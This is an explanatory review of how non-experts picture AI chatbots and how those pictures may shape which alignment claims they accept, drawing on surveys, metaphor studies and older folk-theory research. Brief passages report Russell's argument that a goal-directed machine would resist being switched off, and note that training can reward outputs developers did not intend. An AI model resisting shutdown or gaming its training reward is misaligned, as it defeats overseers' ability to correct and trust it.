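# How non-experts picture AI, and how that affects which alignment claims they accept

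## What are mental models, and what is an alignment claim?

People form ideas about how machines work, which psychologists call mental models or folk theories. Few users of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots have studied machine learning, but most could say something about where the answers come from. Some may think that programmers wrote the rules a chatbot follows (the programmed-rules view) or that it retrieves stored answers from a database (the lookup view). Others think it has thoughts or wishes of its own (the mind view), or that nobody knows or can know what happens inside it (the black-box view).

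Non-experts hear public claims about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. These include warnings that AI could become dangerous, news stories about what scientists have found inside a model, and companies' statements that a product is safe. A person's picture of AI plausibly affects which of these claims they find believable, but few studies have measured both in the same people. Research on older technology is further along, and most of the concepts come from it.

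### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to explain and predict what it does. Psychologists use the term in two rather different senses. For Philip Johnson-Laird, a mental model is a temporary representation that people build in order to reason. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives the example of a man who says that either the market performs better or he won't be able to retire, and then adds that he will be able to retire. On this account, the listener doesn't need formal rules of logic to conclude that the market performs better. The listener pictures two possibilities, rules out the one that the second remark excludes, and draws the conclusion from the one that remains.

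In the other sense, a mental model is knowledge of a domain, such as electricity or home heating, that a person carries from one occasion to the next. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, mainly uses the term this way, and this sense matters most for AI. An experiment that Gentner published in 1983 shows that such models affect people's predictions. Some people think of electric current as water flowing through pipes, others as a crowd moving down a corridor. Batteries are easier to understand in the water picture, where they are pumps, and resistors are easier in the crowd picture, where they are gates. Participants described their picture in a questionnaire and then predicted what various circuits would do. Those with the water picture did better on combinations of batteries, and those with the crowd picture did better on combinations of resistors. The evidence is direct because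 the same people described their models and made the predictions.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished a designer's or teacher's conceptual model of a system *t*, written *C(t)*, from the user's mental model, *M(t)*. *C(t)* should be accurate, consistent and complete, while *M(t)* is usually inaccurate and only has to work. Norman watched people press the CLEAR button on their calculators several times before every problem, whether or not the machine needed it. The habit was wrong as a description of the machine but sensible as a rule, since it was safe on every calculator and saved people from remembering which ones needed it. Norman used *C(M(t))* for a researcher's reconstruction of the user's model. Survey answers about AI can inform that reconstruction, but they don't reveal the model directly, and Gentner warns that people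 often cannot articulate what they know.

Folk theory is the looser term. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) chose "folk" because members of a social group share these theories and pick them up from daily life or from one another. He chose "theory" because they cover many situations, yield predictions and guide behaviour. Megan French and Jeff Hancock later focused on the individual rather than the group. They define a folk theory as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what the person thinks about the system and does with it (quoted in Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020, *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*).

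Mental models and folk theories overlap, but they differ mainly in breadth. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, liken a mental model to a blueprint of the mechanism and describe a folk theory as less formal, less mechanical and covering the whole system. A folk theory can include the motives of the people who built the system, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people and, with two further samples, reduced them to four theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Judging by their names, at least two of these concern the company's intentions as much as how the feed works. Beliefs about those intentions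 will matter when an alignment claim comes from the company that makes the product.

Experts have folk theories too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the speaker's education. A researcher can hold an informal account alongside a technical one.

Alvarado and colleagues avoided the term "mental model" in their study because calling a user's model inaccurate, in Norman's sense, requires a good conceptual model of the system, *C(t)*, to compare it with. YouTube had not published one, and even the engineers who train such systems cannot explain them completely. The same problem applies to AI generally. Particular beliefs about AI can still be plainly false, but there is no complete and correct account to compare a layperson's whole picture with.

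### Thermostats and hackers

Kempton chose to study the thermostat because many people adjust one daily and no exam is required to use it. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then 12 people more closely about heating, and inferred two theories of how people think thermostats work. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the room at the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so turning the dial far up doesn't heat the house faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, so a higher setting sends out more heat per minute. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right. Kempton guessed, from his own interviews and two other small studies, that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

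One informant, Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, said that in a cold house he might turn the dial up high and then down later. He also called himself ignorant about thermostats, though he had just laid out a complete theory of them. Kempton's questions led him to work out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off at night. Seven months later, he reported that the feedback theory hadn't lasted.

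To see whether such theories govern what people do, Kempton looked at hourly recordings of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed when people got up, went out or went to bed, while in another someone changed it almost every waking hour. These patterns fit the two theories, but he had no interviews from those houses, and he conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could also produce the frequent changes. The link from theory to behaviour therefore rests on what his informants said they did, plus inference. Some behavioural records also fit either theory, because the settings rarely change. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* reports a year of radiator settings from 47 flats, and in 24.5% of them the residents hardly touched the controls.

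Turning the heat down at night saves fuel. This is obvious under the valve theory, in which a lower setting means less heat and less fuel. But the husband of one of Kempton's informants held the feedback theory and rejected the advice, because he reasoned that reheating everything in the house each morning would burn whatever the night had saved. He understood the thermostat correctly but misjudged the fuel use because he had no theory of how a warmer house loses more heat. Kempton feared that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved.

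Attempts to correct people often failed anyway. Three people who held the feedback theory told him they had repeatedly tried to stop a spouse from turning up the thermostat to heat the house faster. He thought they failed because they were passing on a single fact when they needed to replace a whole theory that already worked well enough for the spouse.

Rick Wash found a similar obstacle in computer security. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), he interviewed 33 home computer users and identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers. In one of them, hackers are criminals who go after "big fish", meaning rich or important people. Someone who believes this would think an attack on an ordinary family's laptop is unlikely, and so would assume that advice about firewalls and updates is for other people. They could understand the advice and believe the experts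 are honest, but still see no reason to act on it.

In another model, viruses are badly written software, an extreme kind of bug that does harm only when someone installs and runs it. Advice to be careful with downloads then makes sense, but antivirus software looks like a waste of money for a careful person. Someone who pictures the hacker as a burglar trying every door, by contrast, sees their computer as a possible target and has a reason to listen to advice about securing it. People's beliefs about how the harm happens determine what seems possible to them, and therefore which advice sounds relevant.

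Wash argued that these pictures helped make botnets hard to eliminate, because home users didn't think they had to defend against them. A botnet is a network of ordinary computers that criminals secretly take over to attack someone else. The criminals want the computers' internet connections, so they don't care how much the owners earn.

Wash's evidence is direct because the same people described the threat and said what they did about the advice. But it is self-reported by a few dozen people, and some of their reasons may be excuses they thought of afterwards. *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015) followed up with a survey of a large representative sample of American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and they were the least likely to say that they protected their computers. This is a correlation, and a lack of interest in computers could explain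 both the weak beliefs and the lack of protection. Still, it suggests that a vague picture of the threat may do less to make people act than a definite but wrong one.

No participant in these studies judged a claim about AI, so we can only infer that the same pattern applies to such claims. If it does, a person who thinks programmers wrote every instruction an AI follows may hear a warning about unintended goals as a complaint about careless programmers, and expect more careful programming to fix the problem.

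### Three stances towards a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do, and a thermostat illustrates all three. In the physical stance, we reason from materials and the laws of nature. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and reason from what the device is for. A thermostat is meant to start the furnace when the room gets too cold, so we expect it to do that unless it is broken. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. We predict that the thermostat will start the furnace because it thinks the room is cold and wants it warmer.

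People take the intentional stance towards one another all day. On one popular account, they do this by drawing on a theory of human behaviour stored in their brains, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* calls the "theory-theory". People can take this stance towards a device without holding the mind view. Kempton's informants spoke of the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", and he summed up the feedback theory, the more accurate of his two theories, as a little person working a switch. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers of semi-autonomous cars, one of whom said that his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Explanations like this helped drivers decide when to rely on the car and when to take over.

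Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far we should go in attributing mental states to language models. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that most people deal with these systems on the false assumption that they have mental states like a person's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives everyday attributions more credit. It argues that scientists may overrule them, but should either explain why people got it wrong or give good independent grounds for the surprising conclusion. The case for overruling an attribution can also depend on how metaphysically demanding the mental state is.

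The difference can show when a chatbot gives a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of what happens when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Heavy users and people with a computer science background took the nonsense for an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, found it uncanny, and came away with a general fear of AI. In Dennett's terms, the experienced users switched to the design stance, while the novices kept to the intentional stance. This comes close to showing that how people picture AI is linked to how dangerous they think it is, though the novices were reacting to the model's output rather than to an argument.

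### How a chatbot is made

Perry and Ammari stress that AI systems acquire their features by learning, unlike a thermostat, which an engineer designs for a purpose. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a network containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, though nobody has typed in a rule of grammar or a list of capital cities.

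At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In further training, developers show it good replies, then let it write its own, which people or other AI models score. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer. Many models learn in this way to write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text before the answer. Training favours whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted.

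When someone uses the chatbot, the company usually places instructions in ordinary language before the user's message, about things like tone and forbidden topics. The model processes all of this as text. It then produces a reply token by token, picking each token from the probable candidates and adding it to the text before picking the next. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout the conversation. Some chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text.

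Each lay view is partly right about how models work. People do write instructions for chatbots, but a model follows them because training made that likely, whereas an ordinary program executes its commands as written. Models can recite some passages word for word, and a search tool does look things up, but a typical reply is calculated rather than retrieved from a store of answers. The black-box view is right that developers can inspect every weight and still not know what most of them contribute, though interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has explained some of it. Knowing how models are made settles least about the mind view, because it explains why a chatbot writes like a person whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

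### Alignment claims, and reasons to accept them

An alignment claim is any public claim about whether an AI system is or will be aligned. Some are risk arguments, which give reasons to expect harm. In a well-known example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

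Other claims explain a model's inner workings. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when their model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked out possible rhyme words before starting the second line, then wrote towards one of them. Findings like this matter for alignment because they show whether a model plans ahead, and so whether there are plans to inspect.

An assurance is a statement by a company, tester or certifier that a system is acceptably safe. For example, Anthropic judged in a 2025 report that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4 acting on misaligned goals and so contributing to a later catastrophe.

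Listeners have to accept different things to believe each of these claims. Anyone can follow Russell's argument without technical knowledge if they grant that a machine can have something like a goal. To believe the rhyming result, they need some confidence in a method that few people could check. To believe the assurance, they also need confidence in the company, including its willingness to publish bad news about itself.

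Accepting a claim means treating it as true, and being justified in accepting it means having good reasons to do so. People can easily accept a claim without good reasons, or have good reasons and still not accept it. The valve theorists who turned down the heat at night had accepted a true claim for a false reason. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment that shows how people come to accept claims without good reasons. Participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine. Other participants read the same puzzle with "Italians" in place of "wine-drinkers", and hardly any concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. The logic is identical and neither conclusion follows. Participants who reached a believable conclusion stopped there, while those who reached an absurd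 one looked for a counterexample.

If people treat alignment claims in the same way, they will give too little scrutiny to claims that fit their picture of AI and more to claims that conflict with it. A sceptic who thinks of AI as a lookup table may accept a weak assurance that it is safe, and someone who thinks it has a mind may accept a weak warning. Laypeople can't rerun a laboratory's tests, but they can reasonably judge a claim by indirect evidence, such as whether outsiders had access to the system, whether the speaker gains from being believed, and whether other specialists agree. A survey can measure whether a safety report reassures readers, but whether they ought to be reassured depends on which problems the report's tests could have detected.

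## What do people think is happening inside an AI system?

Most American adults think a chatbot looks up its answers, and about a third think it learned to write from rules that programmers set. Few say AI is already conscious, but many think there is a small chance it has feelings. Pollsters seem to have rarely asked whether anyone knows what happens inside an AI system, so it is hard to say how many people think nobody does.

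The four views are hard to count because they concern different questions. The programmed-rules view is about where an AI's behaviour comes from, and includes the belief that the AI does only what its written instructions say. The lookup view is about where a particular answer comes from, such as a database or a script. The mind view is about whether the AI has wishes or intentions, and the black-box view is about whether anyone can know what happens inside. People can hold two views at once. One American, asked for a metaphor, wrote that AI was as if "google pretended to be a human", which only partly fits the lookup view.

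### Stored answers and written rules

The best estimate of how common the first two views are comes from the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank. Searchlight and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults in August 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. Searchlight's write-up focused on attitudes to AI, but it released the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra used that dataset to break down the answers about how chatbots work in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

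Searchlight gave people four options for what chatbots mainly do, and 86% correctly chose writing and answering questions with text. A few chose playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. People did not agree on how chatbots write and answer questions.

| Question | Answer chosen | Share of adults | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Lookup |
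| | Predicting the next words from learned patterns | 28% | None (roughly correct) |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Lookup |
| | Nothing: a human in the background writes the answer | 6% | None |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | None (roughly correct) |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% | Programmed rules |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Lookup |

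Two-thirds of adults chose some form of the lookup view, if we count the database and the script together, as the view's definition does. The programmed-rules figure is harder to interpret. A third of respondents said that people wrote the rules, but Searchlight did not ask whether they thought the AI could do anything beyond those rules. For claims about alignment, that belief matters more than the belief that people wrote the rules.

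The two questions also show that some people understand how an AI is trained but not how it answers. Since 39% said that the AI had read huge amounts of text and only 28% said that it predicts words, at least 11% of adults must have combined the reading with one of the other three accounts of how it responds. That combination makes sense if you imagine the AI as a librarian with a perfect memory, who has read everything and now finds the right page.

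Mishra found that older people tended to choose the programmers' rules, while Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to say that AI learned from text. College graduates and frequent users also did better on that question. But using a chatbot didn't help people understand what it does when it answers. Among regular users, 27% chose prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. This may be because a person types a question and gets an answer, as they would with a search engine, and nothing on the screen shows that the words come from a calculation.

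Users and non-users were about equally likely to know what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". When Searchlight asked, 52% of non-users and 49% of users knew that it means making things up, a gap too small to mean much when the margin of error for the full sample is 3.2 points. Of all respondents, 21% thought it means the AI is creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it means too many questions have overwhelmed the AI.

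The question Mishra relies on tested whether people knew a piece of jargon, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that about half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may never have heard the term for it. Many people do expect AI to make mistakes. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026, 45% trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" to provide accurate information.

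Mishra's larger worry is that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is a plausible inference, but his analysis doesn't compare the trust of people who chose the database with that of people who chose prediction. People who picture a database might instead trust the chatbot less, because they expect the database to be out of date or badly filled in. The dataset covers attitudes as well as beliefs about how AI works, so researchers could look for a correlation, but that wouldn't show whether the lookup view leads anyone to accept a company's safety claim.

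The lookup view is correct in some cases besides web search. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes the model from the product around it, which may also include a store of saved information about the user. If a chatbot remembers your daughter's name from last month, the product has probably saved the name and put it back into the text that the model processes. People go wrong when they assume that the system looks up every answer, including those for which it consulted nothing.

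Institutions can encourage the same mistake. Policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn authors that a language model may reproduce chunks of existing text. The warning is accurate, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that it reinforces the idea that a model works like a lookup table and distracts from a more common problem, the uncredited paraphrase of other people's ideas.

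The programmed-rules view has some truth in it as well. Besides giving the model standing instructions, companies add filters that can block a question or an answer. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the reason may well be a rule that somebody wrote, but it may also be training, which leaves no rule to read. That training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can simply remove it, although some people picture it as a safety filter over a neutral core.

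Even the survey's correct answer can mislead people. Someone who says that a chatbot predicts words has described its basic training well, but may then conclude that it is "just autocomplete" and can't do much. A company can connect the same word predictor to a search tool, a database and software that carries out its commands, and what the whole system can do depends on all of these. So some of the 28% could dismiss a serious warning about AI because they drew the wrong conclusion from a fact, though nobody has checked how many do.

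### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to describe AI in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked each person to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like..." and to explain the choice. The researchers told participants that accuracy didn't matter, blocked copying and pasting, and threw out answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. They collected about 12,000 metaphors over 12 months, with gaps in July 2023 and from May to July 2024.

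Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Less common ones included a library (5%), a genie (4%), a child (4%), a teacher (3%) and a friend (2%). Fifty-seven people (0.5%) called AI a thief.

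If we count the search engine and the library as signs of the lookup view, about 14% of the metaphors express it, whereas two-thirds of respondents chose it from Searchlight's list. The two studies took place at different times, but the difference in format probably explains most of the gap. People may accept an explanation they see in a list but would never have offered themselves, so it is unclear how settled these beliefs are. Metaphors are also hard to sort into views. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which likens AI to a person but for a reason that would apply equally well to an encyclopedia.

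Cheng and colleagues then scored every metaphor for anthropomorphism. They took a sentence such as "AI is a teacher", hid the word for AI, and used a language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" was to fill the gap compared with "it". The score is

*A* = log [(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)],

and a metaphor counted as anthropomorphic if *A* was above zero, meaning that a human pronoun fitted better. "He is a teacher" is a much more natural sentence than "It is a teacher", so that metaphor counts.

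To score a metaphor's warmth, the researchers started with words that earlier studies had linked to warmth or coldness. A language model turned each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction that runs from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score, between −1 and 1, is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction. They scored competence the same way.

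Over the period, as the public was getting used to ChatGPT, anthropomorphism of AI rose by 34% and its perceived warmth by 41%, while its perceived competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god, and fewer compared it to a computer, a search engine or a mirror.

The scores are cruder than the percentages suggest. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" were both scored as warm. A complaint that AI is like a friend who can't get up and leave was scored as cold, which may be right, but also as incompetent, which has little to do with the complaint. Errors like these matter less in an average of a thousand answers than in any single one. The anthropomorphism score is limited in a different way, because it measures how human the comparison is, not what the person believes. Somebody who calls AI a coach may only mean that it gives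 tips. Participants may also have been partly repeating the language they read. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites research showing that computer scientists' own papers have become more anthropomorphic over time, and that news coverage amplifies this.

Participants also answered questions about how far they trusted AI and whether they would use it. Their demographics and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors to the statistical model raised this to 15%, and adding scores for how human-like, warm and competent the metaphors were raised it to 21%. People whose metaphors were warm or competent trusted AI more, and human-likeness had a smaller association in the same direction. The metaphors "god" and "brain" were associated with higher trust, and "thief" with lower trust.

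This evidence is correlational. Thinking of AI as a god might make people trust it, or people who already trust it might choose flattering comparisons. Everyone also gave their metaphor first, so writing "thief" could have made their later answers more negative. Trusting AI in general also differs from believing a particular assurance about it. A person can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still doubt the company's report on whether it would deceive its testers.

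Groups that describe AI in more human-like terms do not always trust it more. Women and non-binary participants gave more anthropomorphic metaphors than men did, but trusted AI less. Participants of colour also gave more anthropomorphic metaphors than white participants, and trusted AI more. The kind of human-like figure people have in mind seems to matter. Women and non-binary participants were more likely to mention robots and genies, and their metaphors were less warm on average, while those of participants of colour were warmer.

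The series ends in August 2024, and there appears to be no later wave, so it is unknown whether the drift towards human comparisons continued. The nearest later data come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 87% had heard of AI chatbots by February 2026, up from 72% in 2024. When asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, about one in ten named robots or science fiction, and only 3% to 4% named search engines. These answers don't show what people think AI is like, because someone who answers "ChatGPT" may picture a database, a friend or nothing in particular.

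### Thoughts and feelings

Most surveys bearing on the mind view ask about consciousness, and their results seem to conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Yet in YouGov's poll, only 7% said some AI systems had already developed consciousness.

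Much of this difference comes from how the questions were worded. Colombatto and Fleming's majority includes people who attributed only a little experience. YouGov's respondents had to say that AI was already conscious, that it would become conscious, that it wouldn't, or that they weren't sure, and 27% weren't sure. A third study falls in between. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults in May 2024 for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16%. Many people, then, don't believe that chatbots are conscious but don't quite rule it out.

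AI researchers gave fairly similar answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked the same question of 582 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and the median answer was 1% and the mean 12%. Both groups thought it more likely than not that such systems would exist by 2100. The public's median estimate of the chance that they would never exist was 25%, compared with 10% among the researchers.

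In the YouGov poll, 9% of people without a college degree said AI is already conscious, compared with 4% of those with one. The figure was 7% for people under 30, 10% for those aged 45 to 64 and 4% for those over 65, so young people aren't especially likely to believe it. Among Hispanic respondents it was 16%, compared with 6% of white and 4% of Black respondents, but the poll included only 156 Hispanic respondents. With numbers this small, the order of the groups could easily change in another poll.

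Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it. Use could produce that impression, since a fluent, friendly conversation feels like company. But people may also talk to a chatbot every day because they were already looking for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of American internet users turn to AI for emotional or social purposes, compared with 66% of daily chatbot users. The correlation between use and attributed experience doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

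People who call a chatbot conscious may not believe it is. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) criticises survey researchers for treating what people report as what they think. It also separates direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "it cares", which normally imply consciousness without mentioning it. A user who would never tell YouGov that a chatbot is conscious might still say every day that it cares about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that attributions also depend on how others present the technology.

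A more serious problem for alignment is that consciousness is the wrong thing to measure, because the mind view, as defined here, includes intentions, which people can attribute to AI without attributing feelings. One of Cheng's participants described AI as a robot that "tries to think" but has no feelings. Machines would need goals, but not feelings, to resist being switched off in the way Russell warns about. A poll finding that 7% of people believe AI is conscious could therefore badly underestimate how many would find his warning natural.

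Still, 59% of the public in Dreksler's survey agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. This is direct evidence of how people link experience with danger, but because the question was about hypothetical systems, it doesn't show that the people who already see a mind in ChatGPT are the ones who find it dangerous.

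In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who had used ChatGPT 3.5, an early version. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, novices took it as the model's own doing, while experienced users saw an error. The nonsense abruptly changed how participants saw the chatbot. It had seemed polite and soothing, but now it seemed either an obscure "alien" or something human-like that might be hostile to humankind.

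People who think of an AI as having a mind can go from seeing it as friendly to seeing it as threatening within one conversation. A novice who already thinks of the chatbot as a considerate helper can explain anything strange it does by saying it wanted to, while someone who sees a malfunction has no reason to ask what it wanted. The study shows this link in the same people, but it had only 20 participants and used a model that is now long out of date.

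Rapp and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that heavier users attributed more mind to ChatGPT. Both can be true, because a regular user may come to feel that the chatbot understands them when a conversation goes well and still recognise a malfunction when it produces nonsense. Rapp and colleagues also grouped regular users with computer scientists, who had other reasons to think of an error.

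The mind view is right that some AI systems behave purposefully. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how a product can treat the model's text as a command, carry it out, and feed the result into the next prompt. An assistant that books a trip this way might find the first hotel full, try another, and then change the flight to match. Dennett's intentional stance works rather well here, though, as with the thermostat, that doesn't show that the system has wishes. A person who expects such a system to work around an obstacle will often predict its behavior better than someone who expects it to follow a fixed script.

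### Nobody knows what happens inside

There is little evidence on the black-box view, partly because "I don't know how it works", "the company won't say how it works" and "nobody knows how it works" can all lead people to answer "don't know". Only the last expresses the black-box view. Another YouGov survey (2026), from April, found that 48% of Americans weren't sure what "LLM" stands for and 34% correctly chose "large language model". Even among daily users of AI, only 41% knew. These figures show how unfamiliar the vocabulary is, but someone who doesn't know the term may well assume that the engineers understand everything.

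Two of Cheng's metaphors come closer. About 4% of participants described AI as a genie, a wizard or some other mysterious being, and 2% as an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space. Those who chose the unexplored realm wrote mostly about wonder and discovery rather than fear. They also seemed to think of AI as not yet understood rather than unknowable, which leaves open the possibility that scientists will come to understand it.

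The only figure for "unknowable" comes from YouGov's spring poll and applies just to consciousness. Asked whether humans could tell if an AI became conscious, 23% of respondents said it would be impossible, 31% said it would be possible and 46% weren't sure. People without a degree were more likely to say impossible (26%) than graduates (17%). In Dreksler's survey, AI researchers and the public both gave a median chance of 60% that we would be able to tell.

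The black-box view is partly right about the model but much less true of the product. The company knows its standing instructions, which filters it has installed, which tools the model can use and what it stores about each user, because its staff wrote or chose all of these. People who believe nobody can know what happens inside an AI may not think to ask about these parts of the product.

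## How settled are these beliefs?

Few people have to explain how a chatbot works, so they may first think about it when a pollster asks. Some report a belief they already had, and others make one up to answer the question. A belief made up during a survey can't explain why someone believed a company's safety claim the week before. Research on social media feeds, the longest record of how people think about algorithms, has found both kinds of belief. Some users acted on a theory for months, while others invented or abandoned one in under an hour.

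### What each method can miss

Researchers mostly use five methods to find out how people picture a machine. Two of these are think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking while they use the machine, and prediction tasks, in which they say what it will do next.

| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | How many people pick each explanation | Guesses, and views that aren't on the list |
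| Open metaphor | The comparison that comes to mind first | Whether the person means it literally |
| Interview | Reasons, and several views at once | Whether the person could predict anything with the theory |
| Think-aloud | How a theory changes during use | What the person would think if they didn't have to talk |
| Prediction task | Whether the person's predictions are right | Which theory the predictions came from |

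Multiple choice gives the clearest percentages, but people with no view can still tick a box. Searchlight's four explanations of how a chatbot answers took 100% of the responses, which left no room for "don't know". Only 6% chose the least popular explanation, a human writing the replies. If people with no view had picked evenly among the four, at most 24% of the sample could have been guessing, and guesses would explain at most 6 of the 45 percentage points for the database. But people rarely guess evenly, and someone with no idea would probably pick whatever sounded most like a computer, which the database does, so the number of guesses could be much higher.

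Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but interviews also have limits. Alvarado and colleagues couldn't determine whether the YouTube viewers they interviewed could "run" a mental model, meaning use it to predict what the system would do.

People also don't always treat machines the way they describe them. In experiments in the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate it. Those who rated it on that same computer were kinder than those who used another computer or paper, though they denied being polite to a machine. Springer and Whittaker (2018) go further in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, writing that people's dealings with computers directly mirror their dealings with one another. If so, someone could correctly tell a pollster that a chatbot predicts words and still respond to its reassurances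 as they would to a friend's. As with the people who spoke of a thermostat "feeling" cold, this wouldn't show that they hold the mind view.

### Theories about feeds and playlists

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom used the site daily. The researchers asked them whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook left anything out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some thought that friends had stopped posting, or had chosen not to share things with them. They had no theory of the algorithm, so some of them wrongly attributed its effects to their friends.

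The researchers then showed everyone the posts that Facebook had hidden from them. As participants looked through these posts, they formed and revised theories about how Facebook chose which ones to hide. The group's later paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), reported ten theories. A poll at the end of the session would have recorded opinions about the algorithm from people who hadn't known it existed an hour or two earlier.

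What they learned still had lasting effects. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Twenty-one were trying to influence what they saw, for example by changing a setting or by "liking" a friend's posts so that more would appear. One woman had stopped using the site because she felt it had lied to her. By contrast, Kempton's informant Bill had dropped his new theory of the thermostat after seven months. The Facebook users had seen which of their own friends' posts they were missing and could do something about it, which may be why the effects lasted. But these changes are self-reported, and only by the participants who replied.

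People who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook longer than the others, but they visited more often, posted more and changed more settings. All seven who managed a page or group knew about it, and they had seen figures for how many people each post reached. These are correlations, but they fit the finding that regular chatbot users understand the answers no better than anyone else.

People also pick up theories from what DeVito and colleagues call "exogenous" sources, those outside a platform, such as other users and the news. If people get most of their ideas about AI this way, a widely reported scandal could change poll results even if nobody used AI any differently.

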